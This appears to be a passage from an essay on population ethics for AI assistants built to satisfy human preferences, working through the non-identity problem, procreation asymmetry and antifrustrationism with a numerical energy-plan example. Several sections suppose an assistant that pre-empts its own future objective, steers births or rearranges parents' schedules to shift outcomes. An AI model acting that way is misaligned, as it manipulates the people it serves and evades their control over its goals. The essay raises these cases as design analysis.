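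In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom's analysis leaves out his concern for future generations, and says that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. That requirement would greatly constrain the companies involved, but it would still leave the decision to living people, who each stand to gain more than a thousand years of life.

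### Everyone who will actually exist

One option is to count the people who will be born and ignore those who never will. In *Utilitarianism*, the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2026), attributes this view to the early utilitarians, from Bentham to Mill. On his reading, they counted the current population and the children who would actually be born, "but not hypothetical additional people who might raise the sum of total utility". They supported limits on population, and one of them, Francis Place, took serious legal risks to publish information about contraception in the 1820s. Quiggin blames Sidgwick for the later idea that the population should grow until total utility is as large as possible.

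This is an appealing description of whose lives matter, but it fails as an instruction to an assistant because who will actually exist depends on which plan the community follows. The table shows how the plans score once the community has chosen, with absence again scored as 0.

| Plan the community follows | Score of Deplete | Score of Conserve | Score of Grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deplete | **140** | 90 | 90 |
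| Conserve | 100 | **170** | 90 |
| Grow | 100 | 90 | **180** |

If the community follows Deplete, the objective includes the preferences of the 10 people born under it. They have 4 each under Deplete and nothing under the other plans, so Deplete comes out best. The same is true of Conserve and Grow, so whichever plan the community follows, the assistant can afterwards judge it the best. Predicting the choice in advance doesn't help, because whichever plan the assistant predicts will come out best.

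The rule fails in the opposite way when lives are bad. Suppose everyone born later had a utility of −2 under every plan. Every plan would then look like a mistake as soon as the community adopted it. Once the community followed Deplete, Deplete would score 80 against 90 for Conserve. Once it followed Conserve, Conserve would score 70 against 100 for Deplete. Grow would do worse still.

Chris Bertram raised the underlying objection in the comments on Quiggin's post, arguing that there is no clear line between actual and hypothetical children, because anyone who will be born might not have been if people had chosen differently. Quiggin answered with the example of a couple deciding whether to have a child. He said they should compare the family with the child to the family without it. The child's happiness counts as much as anyone's in the first case, but they need give it no weight in the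 second, where the child is never born.

This does produce advice, but it abandons the list of actual people. For the energy plans, it counts Conserve's children when assessing Conserve and Grow's children when assessing Grow. The couple, or the assistant, must then decide whether to compare the groups by total or average happiness. The total favors Grow, which is the sort of conclusion Quiggin wants to avoid, while the average favors Conserve. He notes that economists who compare populations almost always use averages.

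### Everyone who might exist

A list of everyone who might exist does not depend on the assistant's advice. In the energy example, the list has 60 names, made up of the 10 present people and the 50 who would be born under one plan or another. Proposing another plan would add names, but if people count as 0 in any plan under which they would not exist, the totals of the existing plans would not change. The trick with the unwanted third plan would therefore no longer work.

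The usual arguments for counting future people do not fully cover merely possible people. Gabriel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's statement that "people matter equally regardless of their temporal location", but someone who never exists has no temporal location. Baum appeals to the enormous number of people who may live in the future, but that number depends partly on what people and machines decide. A better, practical argument for including merely possible people is that the assistant cannot tell them apart from future people when it makes a choice, because its own recommendation may determine who will exist. Leaving out everyone whose existence is uncertain would exclude nearly everyone born in the distant future.

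Counting possible people at full weight can easily let their preferences outweigh those of the living. Under Grow, each present person gives up one unit of utility compared with Deplete, mainly so that 30 people can exist with a utility of 3 each. A designer who finds this excessive could give everyone born later a weight w below 1. Grow then beats Deplete when w exceeds 0.2. This threshold is equivalent to a caring factor of 0.02 from each of 10 people, but the designer sets w, so it does not fall if the living stop caring about later people.

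The designer would also have to avoid counting later people twice. If they are on the list with full weight, and 10 present people each care about them with a factor of 0.1, every unit of their utility counts once directly and once more through present people's concern for them. Deplete then totals 180, Conserve 250 and Grow 270. To prevent this, the assistant would have to separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others, but Russell's definition of a preference combines the two.

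### A list that changes with each birth

Many designers would probably prefer to count present people and add new ones as they are born. Democracies do something similar, except that people must wait about 18 years to vote. This approach is also the most likely meaning of Russell's phrase about the current preferences of current humans. But the assistant's objective today will then conflict with its objective after new people are added, and a capable assistant can foresee this.

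Suppose the community follows Deplete and 10 children are born while the older people are still alive. The assistant could then introduce rationing, which would take 2 units of utility from each older person and give each child 3. Before the births, rationing has a value of −20 under the assistant's objective. After the births, the value is −20 + 30 = +10, so the updated assistant will ration. An assistant that serves only the people on today's list therefore has a reason to prevent rationing before the children are born. It could use up the resources or bind the community to a contract that rules out rationing.

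The assistant could also influence how many children are born. Each child gains 3 units, so seven or more children together gain more than the 20 units the older people lose, but six gain only 18. The assistant therefore serves today's list better by advising present people to have six, unless they want the other four children enough to give up 20 units for them. It might similarly favour the birth of children who would not mind shortages.

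Making the assistant uncertain about preferences does not remove the problem. When Harriet vetoes a hotel booking, the assistant learns about a preference she already had, which helps it achieve its current objective. But the birth of a child changes the objective itself. An assistant that maximises its current objective has no more reason to favour that change than a machine with a fixed goal has to favour a new goal.

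People could also exploit a changing list of whose preferences count. Baum (2024) points out in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that a system which follows the values of everyone currently alive can reward people for changing who is alive. In his most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI to serve all living humans, and a second country kills everyone in the first so that the AI will serve its own people. States have also used fertility policy to keep a particular group in the majority. If AI systems themselves had standing, someone could gain influence by copying software onto more computers.

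Each generation may also not follow the plan of the one before it. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines that the people who control the launch of superintelligence are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry. They prefer to wait a few decades, but by then others have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait. The launch might never happen, even though no generation wanted to rule it out.

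A designer could forbid the assistant to consider how its actions affect the list. That would stop it from favouring six births in order to prevent rationing, but it would also stop it from warning people that a plan would leave their grandchildren very numerous and very poor. The designer could instead have the assistant plan only as far as the list's next update. It would then have no reason to protect today's list, but it could hardly plan at all, because several births every second worldwide would keep updating the list. Baum concludes that designers need a separate standard for which influences on the list are acceptable, and that they can't derive it from the values of the people on the list, since those values depend on who is on it.

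Counting the 10 children from the start would remove the conflict over rationing. The assistant would compare 140 without rationing to 150 with it, and would make the same comparison after the births. It can do this only if it knows in advance that those children will be born. If its advice affects which children are born, it has to compare futures that contain different people.

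## Compare futures that contain different people: the non-identity problem

People usually compare two policies by asking who gains, who loses and by how much. Parfit showed that this method can fail when different people would exist under each policy. A choice can seem wrong because of how it affects later generations, even though those people would never have existed without it. He called this the non-identity problem.

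### How a damaging policy can harm nobody

Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, builds the argument in steps:

1. Who a child is depends on when the parents conceive. If they wait a few months, a different egg and sperm meet, and they have a different child.
2. Large policies change when people conceive, as well as whom they marry. Even small disruptions do this. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early, which Parfit says affected the timing of thousands of conceptions.
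3. The changes spread from one generation to the next until, as in the example of the two energy policies, nobody alive would have been born under the other policy. Parfit asks how many people today could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.
4. If a policy is the reason you exist, and your life is worth living, the policy has not made you worse off.
5. A policy can therefore leave later people much worse off than others would have been, without being worse for any of them.

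Some philosophers reject the first step as a claim about what is possible. They think that if Plato's parents had stayed childless and another couple's child had written *The Republic*, that child would have been Plato. Parfit replies that even they should admit such coincidences don't in fact happen.

He contrasts two disasters. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. The same people would have been born if he had checked the tank, so his laziness is worse for them. In the other, a society chooses the riskier of the two energy policies and a similar catastrophe follows, but the victims would not have existed under the safer policy.

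Parfit's depletion case has the same structure as the choice between Deplete and Conserve. Using up resources raises the quality of life slightly for two centuries and may then lower it a great deal. Everyone born under Deplete has a utility of 4. If that means a life well worth living, none of them is worse off because of the choice, since 10 different people would have been born under Conserve.

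Suppose the assistant measures a person's complaint against a plan by how much better off that person would be under the alternative. Each present person has a complaint of 1 against Conserve, for a total of 10, and nobody has a complaint against Deplete. An assistant that minimises complaints, or adds up gains and losses to particular people, must recommend Deplete. It would do so even if Conserve gave the next generation 800 each instead of 8.

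If the same 10 people were born under both plans, each would have a complaint of 4 against Deplete, and the assistant would recommend Conserve by 40 to 10. If only some of them were born under both, the assistant would recommend Conserve only if there were at least three such people. The recommendation therefore depends on how many conceptions the choice of plan affects, which is an odd basis for energy policy.

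In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) argues that appealing to some other complaint, such as a violation of later people's right to a decent environment, won't solve the problem. He imagines two women. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that causes no trouble until it kills the child at 40. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think Sarah may have a child but Clare should wait. Yet if both women conceive now, they treat their children in exactly the same way. The only relevant difference is that Clare could instead have had another, longer-lived child, who will never exist.

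If Parfit is right, the assistant has to consider both the lives of the people born under Deplete and the people who would have been born under Conserve before it can judge Deplete.

### What adding up utilities changes

An assistant that adds up everyone's utility does consider them. It compares a total of 140 for Deplete with 170 for Conserve and recommends Conserve. The total depends on how many people have each utility, not on who they are, so replacing one group of 10 with another does not by itself change it.

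Because 20 people live under either plan, the designer doesn't have to decide what a utility of zero means, and the average gives the same ranking as the sum, just as with a fixed population. This makes same-number choices easier than different-number choices.

But the assistant now recommends Conserve, a plan that is worse for 10 people and better for nobody. This is hard to reconcile with Russell's recipient-specific notion of benefit, because benefiting someone ordinarily means making that person better off than they would have been. Conserve instead produces a better set of lives, which is an impersonal improvement.

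Harsanyi's theorem does not justify the recommendation either. Only the 10 present people exist under both plans, and they all prefer Deplete as long as they care only about their own lives. If his Pareto condition applied to them alone, the overall ranking would have to put Deplete first. Wolf (2009), in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, notes that climate policy faces the same difficulty. Cutting emissions burdens people alive now, and the people who benefit would not otherwise have existed, so by economists' standard test it is worse for some and better for none.

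In Russell's film test, people watch two of their own possible futures and choose between them. Someone born under Deplete can't make this choice, because they have no life under Conserve to watch. The assistant's judgement that 8 is better than 4 is therefore a comparison between two people, not a preference that any later person has about their own life.

That makes the recommendation more sensitive to errors in comparing people's utilities. If the same 10 people were born under both plans, the assistant could know that each of them would prefer Conserve without putting their utilities on a common scale. When the people differ, it needs that scale to tell which group is better off. If it has overestimated the utilities of Conserve's later people by a factor of two, they really have 4 each, and Deplete scores higher, 140 to 130.

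A designer could read the first principle impersonally, as an instruction to produce as much preference satisfaction as possible, no matter whose. This reading would justify the sum, but it would also give the machine a reason to replace people with others who were easier to satisfy, unless something else in its objective prevented this.

### Whether it matters who is worse off

Parfit argues for an impersonal comparison partly through an example in which the government can afford only one of two medical programmes. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child unless the mother has a simple treatment. The second would test for another condition in women who plan to conceive. This condition causes the same disability in the child but disappears if the woman waits two months before conceiving. With either programme, 1,000 more children a year would be born without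 the disability.

If the government cancels the first programme, 1,000 people a year will be born with a disability they would otherwise not have had, but cancelling the second will not make this difference to anyone, because waiting would have led to different children. Parfit thought the two programmes equally worthwhile. Learning about the non-identity problem did not make him worry less about future generations, and he invited readers to compare their own concern before and after they heard of it.

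He concluded that it makes no moral difference whether the people who are worse off would have existed anyway. He proposed a principle, Q, that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the one with the lower quality of life is worse. If we apply Q to average quality of life, Conserve is better, at 8.5 against 7.

Some people take a middle position, which Parfit calls a two-tier view. They accept that there is a reason to avoid worse lives for later people, but think it is weaker when nobody is worse off than they would have been. An assistant could multiply the 40-unit gap between the two later groups by a weight t. Conserve then wins if 40t is more than the 10 units that present people lose, which means t must be above 0.25. A weight below 1 would make the first medical programme more valuable than the second, and a designer would have to say by how much.

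The best objection to Q is that it leaves out the people whose lives are supposed to matter. Many philosophers think the part of morality concerned with well-being should be about what is good or bad for someone. Parfit eventually called his impersonal defence "a bad mistake". He also knew from the start that Q needs support from a wider theory, because it does not apply to comparisons of either plan with Grow.

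In the 2017 article he explains the same judgements differently. He argues that being brought into existence with a life worth living gives you an "existential benefit", even though never existing would not have been worse for you. On his new Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it would benefit the people in it less than the other outcome would benefit the people in that one. Deplete gives its later people existential benefits of 40 in total, and Conserve gives its later people 80. After the assistant subtracts the 10 units that present people lose under Conserve, Conserve is still better by 30.

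One objection is that a benefit must leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit answers that many good things, such as friendship, are good in themselves and not just better than the alternative. Even if he is right, the arithmetic doesn't change, but the assistant can now point to 10 people whom Conserve benefits, provided the community follows its advice. If the community chooses Deplete, the people who would have received the larger benefit never exist. The Wide Principle therefore comes closer than Q to Russell's idea of benefiting particular humans, but only by stretching the idea of a benefit. It also implies that creating a happy person is good for that person, which many people who worry about Deplete would deny.

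### Accepting that Deplete wrongs nobody

The philosopher David Boonin thinks the argument succeeds. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem* (2019), he describes the problem as five plausible premises that lead to an implausible conclusion, and defends his earlier proposal to accept the conclusion. In his standard example, Wilma could avoid conceiving a child with a disability by taking pills first, but she finds this inconvenient and conceives straight away. Boonin agrees that the result is far worse for human well-being overall, but he denies that Wilma does anything wrong.

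Boonin tries to make this easier to believe by pointing out that it is often permissible not to produce the better outcome. Most people think it would be good to send a charity enough money to save a distant child's life, but not wrong to keep the money. He also suggests an explanation for the contrary intuition: when people are badly off, someone has usually made them worse off, and it is hard to keep in mind that this case is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Nonidentity Problem* describes this explanation and replies that philosophers have had the distinction clearly in mind for decades, and most of them still think depletion is wrong.

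Boonin admits that his view is harder to accept when the risky energy policy kills tens of thousands of people. Parfit's main objection uses a case in which the better option requires no sacrifice. Suppose Conserve gave present people 10 each, just as Deplete does. Conserve would then lead to much better lives without making anyone worse off, yet on Boonin's view choosing Deplete would still not be wrong. Parfit finds it more plausible that making things go much worse is wrong if you could have avoided it without making anyone worse off, violating anyone's rights or doing anything else objectionable. This seems to me a good reason to reject a complaints-only objective, but it doesn't settle how much present people should give up when the better plan does require a sacrifice.

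On Boonin's view, Deplete is not wrong, but an assistant need not recommend it. If the designer uses the view to rule out wrongful plans and then lets present people choose for themselves, they will choose Deplete. If the assistant instead ranks the remaining plans by how good their outcomes are, it can still recommend Conserve. This second assistant resembles an act-consequentialist, who thinks the right act is always the one with the best outcome. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* points out that act-consequentialists reject one of Boonin's premises, because an act can have a worse outcome than another without wronging anyone.

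### Counting roles instead of people

Another answer keeps the idea of a complaint but changes who has it. In *Voices from another world*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2007) distinguishes what is worse for a particular individual from what is worse for whoever fits a description. Wolf quotes his example of Mary, who conceives a child with a medical problem, Mariette, when she could have waited and conceived a healthy one. Mary has not made Mariette worse off, but she has made things worse for "her child", since that description would have applied to a healthier child if she had waited. Mariette can complain that Mary showed too little concern for her child, because Mariette is that child.

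Wolf defends a similar view. If you roll boulders down a mountain for fun, you have a duty to anyone who might be on the path below, even if you don't know who they are. A will can leave money to a couple's fourth child before they have conceived one. Wolf argues that duties to future generations work the same way, and that genetic differences between the people who might fill a role are morally irrelevant.

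An assistant could therefore keep a list of roles, such as "the first person born in the next generation". Each of the 10 roles has a utility of 4 under Deplete and 8 under Conserve. The total complaint is 40 against Deplete and 10 against Conserve, so the assistant recommends Conserve. This method is convenient for a designer because the same roles exist under both plans, even though different people fill them.

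Parfit had rejected an earlier theory that identified people by descriptions. He was the second of his mother's three children, and the theory implied that if she had not conceived him when she did, he would have been his own younger sister. Wolf replies that "the same person" can mean different things for different purposes. Parfit and his sister are different people for almost every purpose, but under a will that mentions only "my second child", the beneficiary is whoever is born second.

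A more serious objection is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an explanatory gap. Telling Mariette that "Mary's child" could have been healthier does not identify anything bad that Mary did to Mariette. A role has no life or preferences of its own, so the assistant can say that the role has 8 instead of 4 only by comparing two different people who might fill it, as it did when it used the sum.

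The choice of roles can also affect the answer. Suppose two children will be born under either of two plans. The first-born has 4 and the second-born 8 under one plan, and these numbers are reversed under the other. If the roles follow birth order, each plan gives one child a complaint of 4. If the roles are "the worse-off child" and "the better-off child", neither plan gives anyone a complaint. The two plans have equal totals either way, but a designer who wants to prevent large individual complaints would have to justify one set of roles. Grow also has 20 roles that nobody fills under the other plans. In a note, Wolf acknowledges that different-number choices are a problem for the view but does not work out a solution.

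### Separating suffering from happiness

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, the philosopher Theron Pummer (2024) tries to solve the problem using only what particular people could say for or against a choice from their own point of view. People who never exist have no complaints, but those who do exist can complain about the suffering in their lives, even if they are glad to be alive overall.

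Pummer distinguishes two kinds of reason. A requiring reason counts towards making an act obligatory. A permitting reason can make an act permissible but not obligatory. If you could save a stranger only by losing your legs, the stranger's life gives you a requiring reason to help, and the loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason not to. Applied to creating people, the view has four main parts:

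- The suffering a life would contain is a requiring reason not to create it.
- The happiness it would contain is not a requiring reason to create it.
- That happiness is a permitting reason to create it, but only so far as the alternative contains less happiness.
- If the same person would exist either way, there is a requiring reason to make that person happier.

Suppose you can create Amy, with 60 years of happiness and 6 months of suffering, or Bobby, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering, or nobody. Amy's suffering is a requiring reason not to create her. Her happiness makes it permissible to create her if the only alternative is to create nobody, but not if you could create Bobby, who would be just as happy. It is therefore wrong to create Amy in this case.

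To apply this, the assistant needs to know how much happiness and suffering each life contains, and a single utility doesn't tell it. Here are three ways in which later people could have 4 each under Deplete and 8 each under Conserve. The last two columns show the strength of the requiring reasons for each plan, with every unit counting equally. (Pummer leaves open how to weigh existing people's interests against these reasons.)

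| Each later life under Deplete | Each later life under Conserve | For Conserve, from later people's suffering | For Deplete, from present people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 happiness, 5 suffering | 9 happiness, 1 suffering | **40** | 10 |
| 4 happiness, 0 suffering | 8 happiness, 0 suffering | 0 | **10** |
| 5 happiness, 1 suffering | 9 happiness, 1 suffering | 0 | **10** |

The assistant recommends Conserve in the first case and Deplete in the other two, although the utilities are the same in all three.

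Pummer accepts the second result. He suspects that people who object to it have failed to imagine lives without any pain, boredom or frustration. The third result is harder to accept because ordinary lives contain some suffering. He therefore adds a Silencing Principle, under which a person's extra happiness can partly or completely cancel the reason against creating that person. In the third case, the extra happiness of Conserve's later people can cancel the reason their suffering gives against Conserve, while the suffering of Deplete's later people still counts against Deplete.

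Even with complete silencing, this repair can't make the reason to prefer Conserve stronger than the suffering in the lives under Deplete, which is 10 units in the third case. That only equals the 10 units that present people would lose, so the options tie, and they would still tie if Conserve gave later people 900 units of happiness each instead of 9. Pummer says he is not committed to this exact principle, but the limit is a serious problem for a planner who thinks that much happier lives are worth some sacrifice. His view does well in realistic cases where depletion causes disease, hunger and violence.

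It also makes a consistent ranking difficult. Pummer discusses the following three options, each of which contains two people:

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | never exists |
| B | never exists | 100 | 50 |
| C | 50 | never exists | 100 |

Amy is better off under A than C, Bobby under B than A, and Carley under C than B. If only people who exist in both options being compared can complain, A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A. An assistant that compared the options in pairs could recommend one switch after another and end up where it started. Adding up utilities avoids this cycle because each option totals 150, so all three rank equally. Pummer mentions several possible solutions, including treating all three options as permissible, but does not choose among them.

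### Treating later people as a continuation of the present

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, changes the idea of identity itself. He treats a self as a pattern of memories, values and relationships that other people and machines can carry to a greater or lesser degree. An agent with this view would try to make the following sum as large as possible:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

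Here w is someone's well-being and c is how closely that person is connected to the agent's pattern. A community can have a pattern too, made up of its laws, shared memories, trust and local history. Hendrycks thinks a public planner should maximise well-being, weighted by each person's connection to that pattern.

Hendrycks applies this to a society that enjoys a short boom by using up public assets and neglecting maintenance. The boom changes who is born, so the people who later struggle cannot say that it made them worse off. In his view, the planner doesn't need to find a particular victim, because later people continue the community's pattern whoever they are, and the boom leaves that pattern in worse condition.

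For the energy plans, suppose each present person has a connectedness of 1 and each later person has a connectedness of r. With the utilities as a measure of well-being, Deplete scores 100 + 40r and Conserve scores 90 + 80r, so Conserve wins if r is above 0.25. Hendrycks expects connectedness to fall over time as information gets lost between generations. Suppose r is 0.5 for the first generation and halves with each one after that. Conserve then wins 130 to 120 if the plans affect the first generation, ties if they affect the second, and loses 105 to 100 if they affect the third.

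Hendrycks welcomes this kind of discount because he thinks people alive today should not have to sacrifice too much for a distant and unfamiliar future. But nuclear waste would hurt unfamiliar people just as badly. His formula can also favour worse lives in the near future. Suppose Deplete's children would keep more of the community's customs, so their connectedness would be 0.6 and that of Conserve's children 0.3. Deplete would then score 124 and Conserve 114, although the lives of Deplete's children would be only half as good. Russell's provisional rule of treating everyone equally would not allow this.

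### When the assistant can foresee births

Most human advisers never notice the non-identity problem. They assume that the same grandchildren will be born whatever the community does, and they conclude that Deplete would be worse for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Mulgan points out that these advisers make two mistakes. They think that the same people will exist either way, and that a choice can be wrong only if it makes someone worse off. Together these mistakes lead to the right answer, and Mulgan suggests that a good moral code might teach people both.

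An assistant with an accurate model of the world would correct the first mistake. But if its designer had built the second mistake into its objective, the assistant would then recommend Deplete, so improving its predictions would make its advice worse.

The AI would also face the problem in much smaller decisions. Parfit observes that it is usually easier to predict that an act will change who exists than whether it will change how many people exist. A human adviser can safely ignore both effects when recommending a job or a train. An assistant that gives such advice to millions of people predictably changes when many of them come home, and therefore which children some of them conceive. Even Harriet's hotel booking could affect which child she has if she and her partner were trying for a baby.

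The human adviser also has the excuse of not knowing who will be born. Before the community chooses a plan, any particular possible child has a tiny chance of being born, and that chance may be about the same under Deplete as under Conserve. From that point of view, Conserve is better for each possible child, because it offers the same chance of a life with a utility of 8 instead of 4. The assistant could use this argument too if it knew only that the two plans would lead to different people, but not once it could predict which child would be born under which plan. Nobody can make that prediction for a whole country, but an assistant that schedules treatment at a fertility clinic may know which embryo each schedule would use.

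Foresight could also give the assistant a reason to change who is born. Suppose again that three of the 10 later people would exist under both plans. Their complaints against Deplete total 12, while present people's complaints against Conserve total 10, so an assistant that minimises complaints recommends Conserve. But if it could get the parents of those three people to conceive a month later under Deplete, perhaps by rearranging their work schedules, three different children would be born and the 12 units of complaint would disappear. It could then recommend Deplete, even though the new children would be just as badly off as the original three would have been. An assistant that adds up everyone's utility has no such reason to interfere, because a utility of 4 counts the same whoever has it.

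## Decide whether creating a satisfied person is a gain

An assistant that adds up utilities can easily compare two groups of the same size. But when a plan adds people, the assistant has to compare each new person's life with that person never existing, and nobody's preferences provide that comparison. A woman can say she is glad to have been born, but if her parents had never met, she would have had no preferences, so her utility in that outcome is undefined.

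Economists who study fertility have the same difficulty. *Efficiency with endogenous population growth. Do children have too many rights?* (Pérez-Nievas, 2023) quotes Mikhail Golosov, Larry Jones and Michèle Tertilt, who call the preferences of the unborn "inherently impossible to observe". Pérez-Nievas adds that any rule for comparing different populations involves a value judgement.

The earlier totals for everyone who might exist contained such a judgement, because they scored each absent person as 0. Suppose the score is a instead. Of the 60 possible people in the energy example, 40 are absent under Deplete, 40 under Conserve and 20 under Grow, so the totals are:

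- Deplete: 140 + 40a
- Conserve: 170 + 40a
- Grow: 180 + 20a

Grow wins only if a is below 0.5. If a is 1, Conserve wins by 210 to 200. The assistant couldn't learn from anyone's behaviour whether a is 0 or 1, so the designer has to choose. The choice sets the zero point, which is the utility at which adding a person leaves the total unchanged.

People's own preferences can at least give the scale a meaningful 0. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, treats a life as not worth living if it is worse than a life spent in a permanent coma. An assistant could find out how bad things would have to get before people would rather be permanently unconscious, and call that level 0. But this compares two lives the same person might have, so it doesn't show that a life at 3 is a gain of 3 over no life at all.

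### Making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson thought that creating a satisfied person is not a gain. He favoured "making people happy" but was neutral about "making happy people", a slogan quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to conceive a child who was certain to suffer terribly, and many think that a couple who could have a happy child do nothing wrong by staying childless. These two judgements form the procreation asymmetry. In its strict version, there is no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be worth living. In a weaker version, there is some reason, but it is much weaker than the reason not to create a miserable person.

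Frick gives some evidence of how strong the intuition is that creating a satisfied person isn't in itself a gain. The philosopher John Broome argued against it for almost fifteen years and admits that he still feels it strongly. Broome also notes that when governments decide how much to spend on road safety, they count the people whose lives they might save but not those people's descendants, whose total well-being would be far greater. This may be an accounting habit more than a moral conviction. On average, participants in experiments by Caviola and colleagues didn't share the intuition.

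Narveson explained the asymmetry by asking who could complain. A miserable child can complain that her parents created her, but a happy child who never exists can't complain. Timothy Sprigge answered that a happy child who does exist has a reason to be grateful, and it is unclear why an assistant should count possible complaints but not possible gratitude. Pummer gives suffering and happiness different roles, which avoids relying on complaints about never existing.

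### Preferences as debts

Another possible explanation is that anyone who has a preference can be disappointed. In the second edition of *Practical Ethics* (1993), the philosopher Peter Singer compared creating a preference to entering a debt in a ledger. Satisfying the preference cancels the debt but adds no credit.

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues at length for the same idea, which he calls antifrustrationism. He thinks that, all else being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and a frustrated one is worse than either. "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences," he writes, in a passage quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*. In one of his examples, somebody paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now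 has an extra satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that this benefits her.

Parfit had described a more elaborate case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you'll wake up every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful. It would become very painful if it went unsatisfied for an hour, but you will always have plenty of the drug. The injections don't feel good or bad either, and your days otherwise go on as before.

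Almost nobody would want this offer, even though you would gain thousands of strong desires and satisfy them all. It would be an excellent offer if every satisfied desire made a life better in proportion to its strength. Parfit proposed counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of it. If you compared your life with and without the addiction, you would presumably choose the life without it.

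Russell's film test is global in this sense, so if his machine correctly predicted which film Harriet would choose, it wouldn't give her the drug. The test protects people who already exist, but it doesn't settle what to do about new people, who have no earlier preferences about which life to lead.

The drug case therefore gives Fehige only partial support. It is a good argument against counting desires one by one, but Parfit deliberately left out everything people usually value about having a desire satisfied. Someone who comes to love music also acquires desires she didn't have before, and most people would say her life is richer for it. Fehige could reply that she already wanted a rich and enjoyable life, and that the music satisfied this older desire. He couldn't say the same of a newborn, who had no older desire to satisfy. Whether a whole satisfied life is worth creating remains open,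 and people who think it is can agree that the injections are worthless.

Some philosophers would also resist Parfit's conclusion about the drug. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood defends the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. He argues that several kinds of desire that critics call defective, including artificially aroused ones, are either not really defective or defective in a way the theory can accommodate. An assistant built on a theory like his would have less reason to refuse to create desires in order to satisfy them.

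### Why Fehige's assistant would advise against births

Applying Fehige's view to the energy plans requires knowing how far each person is from having everything they want. Let full satisfaction be 12, so that a person with a utility of 9 has a frustration of 3. Suppose there is also a fourth plan, No births, under which present people use up the resources, have no children, and stay at 10 each.

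| Plan | Frustration of present people | Frustration of people born later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deplete | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Conserve | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Grow | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| No births | 20 | 0 | **20** |

The assistant would advise the community to die out. Better lives for later people would hardly help. Even if present people had 10 each and 10 later people had 11.9 each, the total shortfall would be 21, which is worse than the 20 under No births. The plan would tie with No births only if the later people got everything they wanted.

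Each total in the table is 12 times the number of people who exist, minus the sum of their utilities. Fehige's view therefore gives the same ranking as adding up utilities and scoring every absent person as 12, as if never existing were as good as the best possible life. This helps explain why it leads to so few births. The view also still needs a number that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't supply, because the designer must decide what utility counts as full satisfaction.

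One of several replies from defenders is that not everything else is equal, because present people want children and would hate to see humanity end. If No births lowered each of them from 10 to below 5, their total frustration would exceed 70, and the assistant would recommend Conserve.

This reply looks weaker over several generations. Some generation will eventually be the last, and its members will presumably be just as unhappy about being last. Let F be the extra frustration that each person in a last generation of 10 suffers. If the community stops now, total frustration is 20 + 10F. If it follows Conserve and then stops, the total is 70 + 10F. Having children moves the disappointment to the next generation and adds 50 units of ordinary frustration. The reply works only if the last generation is smaller than the present one or minds less, so it supports a gradual decline in population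 more than continued survival.

A second reply is that No births leaves nobody worse off. An Earth without people contains no one who misses being alive, though people who imagine it may picture themselves losing something. The view also doesn't recommend killing, since most people want to go on living and death frustrates that preference. A designer would have to make sure the assistant kept counting the preferences people had while they were alive, because if it stopped counting them at death, killing everyone would reduce total frustration to zero.

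Defenders also say that rival views have worse implications. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) responds to one objection under the title "Comparing repugnant conclusions". Such a comparison can be made with an assistant that adds up utilities. Unlike Fehige's assistant, it would reduce the 10 present people to −100 each, a life of torment, if this allowed 1,000 people to be born with a utility of 3 each. The total would be 2,000, far above anything in the energy example.

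Other essays in the same collection discuss thresholds between mild and extreme suffering. A similar threshold could make Fehige's view less drastic. If the assistant counted only frustration below a utility of 5, for example, the totals would be 10 for Deplete, 60 for Grow and 0 for both Conserve and No births. Ordinary disappointments would no longer count against having children. But the assistant would ignore the difference between a life at 5 and a life at 12, even for someone who already exists.

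These replies haven't ended the dispute. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists eight works that criticise antifrustrationism and proposes a defence of it as a research project. Singer moved away from the ledger view in the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), where he compared a universe full of people with rich and mostly satisfied lives to one without any sentient beings. If preferences are only debts, as the ledger view holds, the empty universe is better. Singer found this hard to accept and considered whether something other than satisfying preferences might have value. Russell's machine couldn't adopt that solution because its only objective is to satisfy preferences.

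### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick wants to keep the asymmetry without treating people as debts. He starts from promises. Knowing you can't keep a promise is a reason not to make it, but being able to keep it is no reason to make it. Similarly, a climber who lacks a working oxygen mask has a reason to stay off Mount Everest, but having one is no reason to climb.

Frick argues that our reasons to make people happy have the same structure:

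1. People's well-being matters only because the people themselves matter.
2. A person matters because of some of their properties, such as being able to choose their own ends.
3. In an outcome where a person never exists, that person has no properties.
4. The happiness a person would have had is therefore no moral concern in an outcome where they never exist, and we have no moral reason to create them just because they would be happy.

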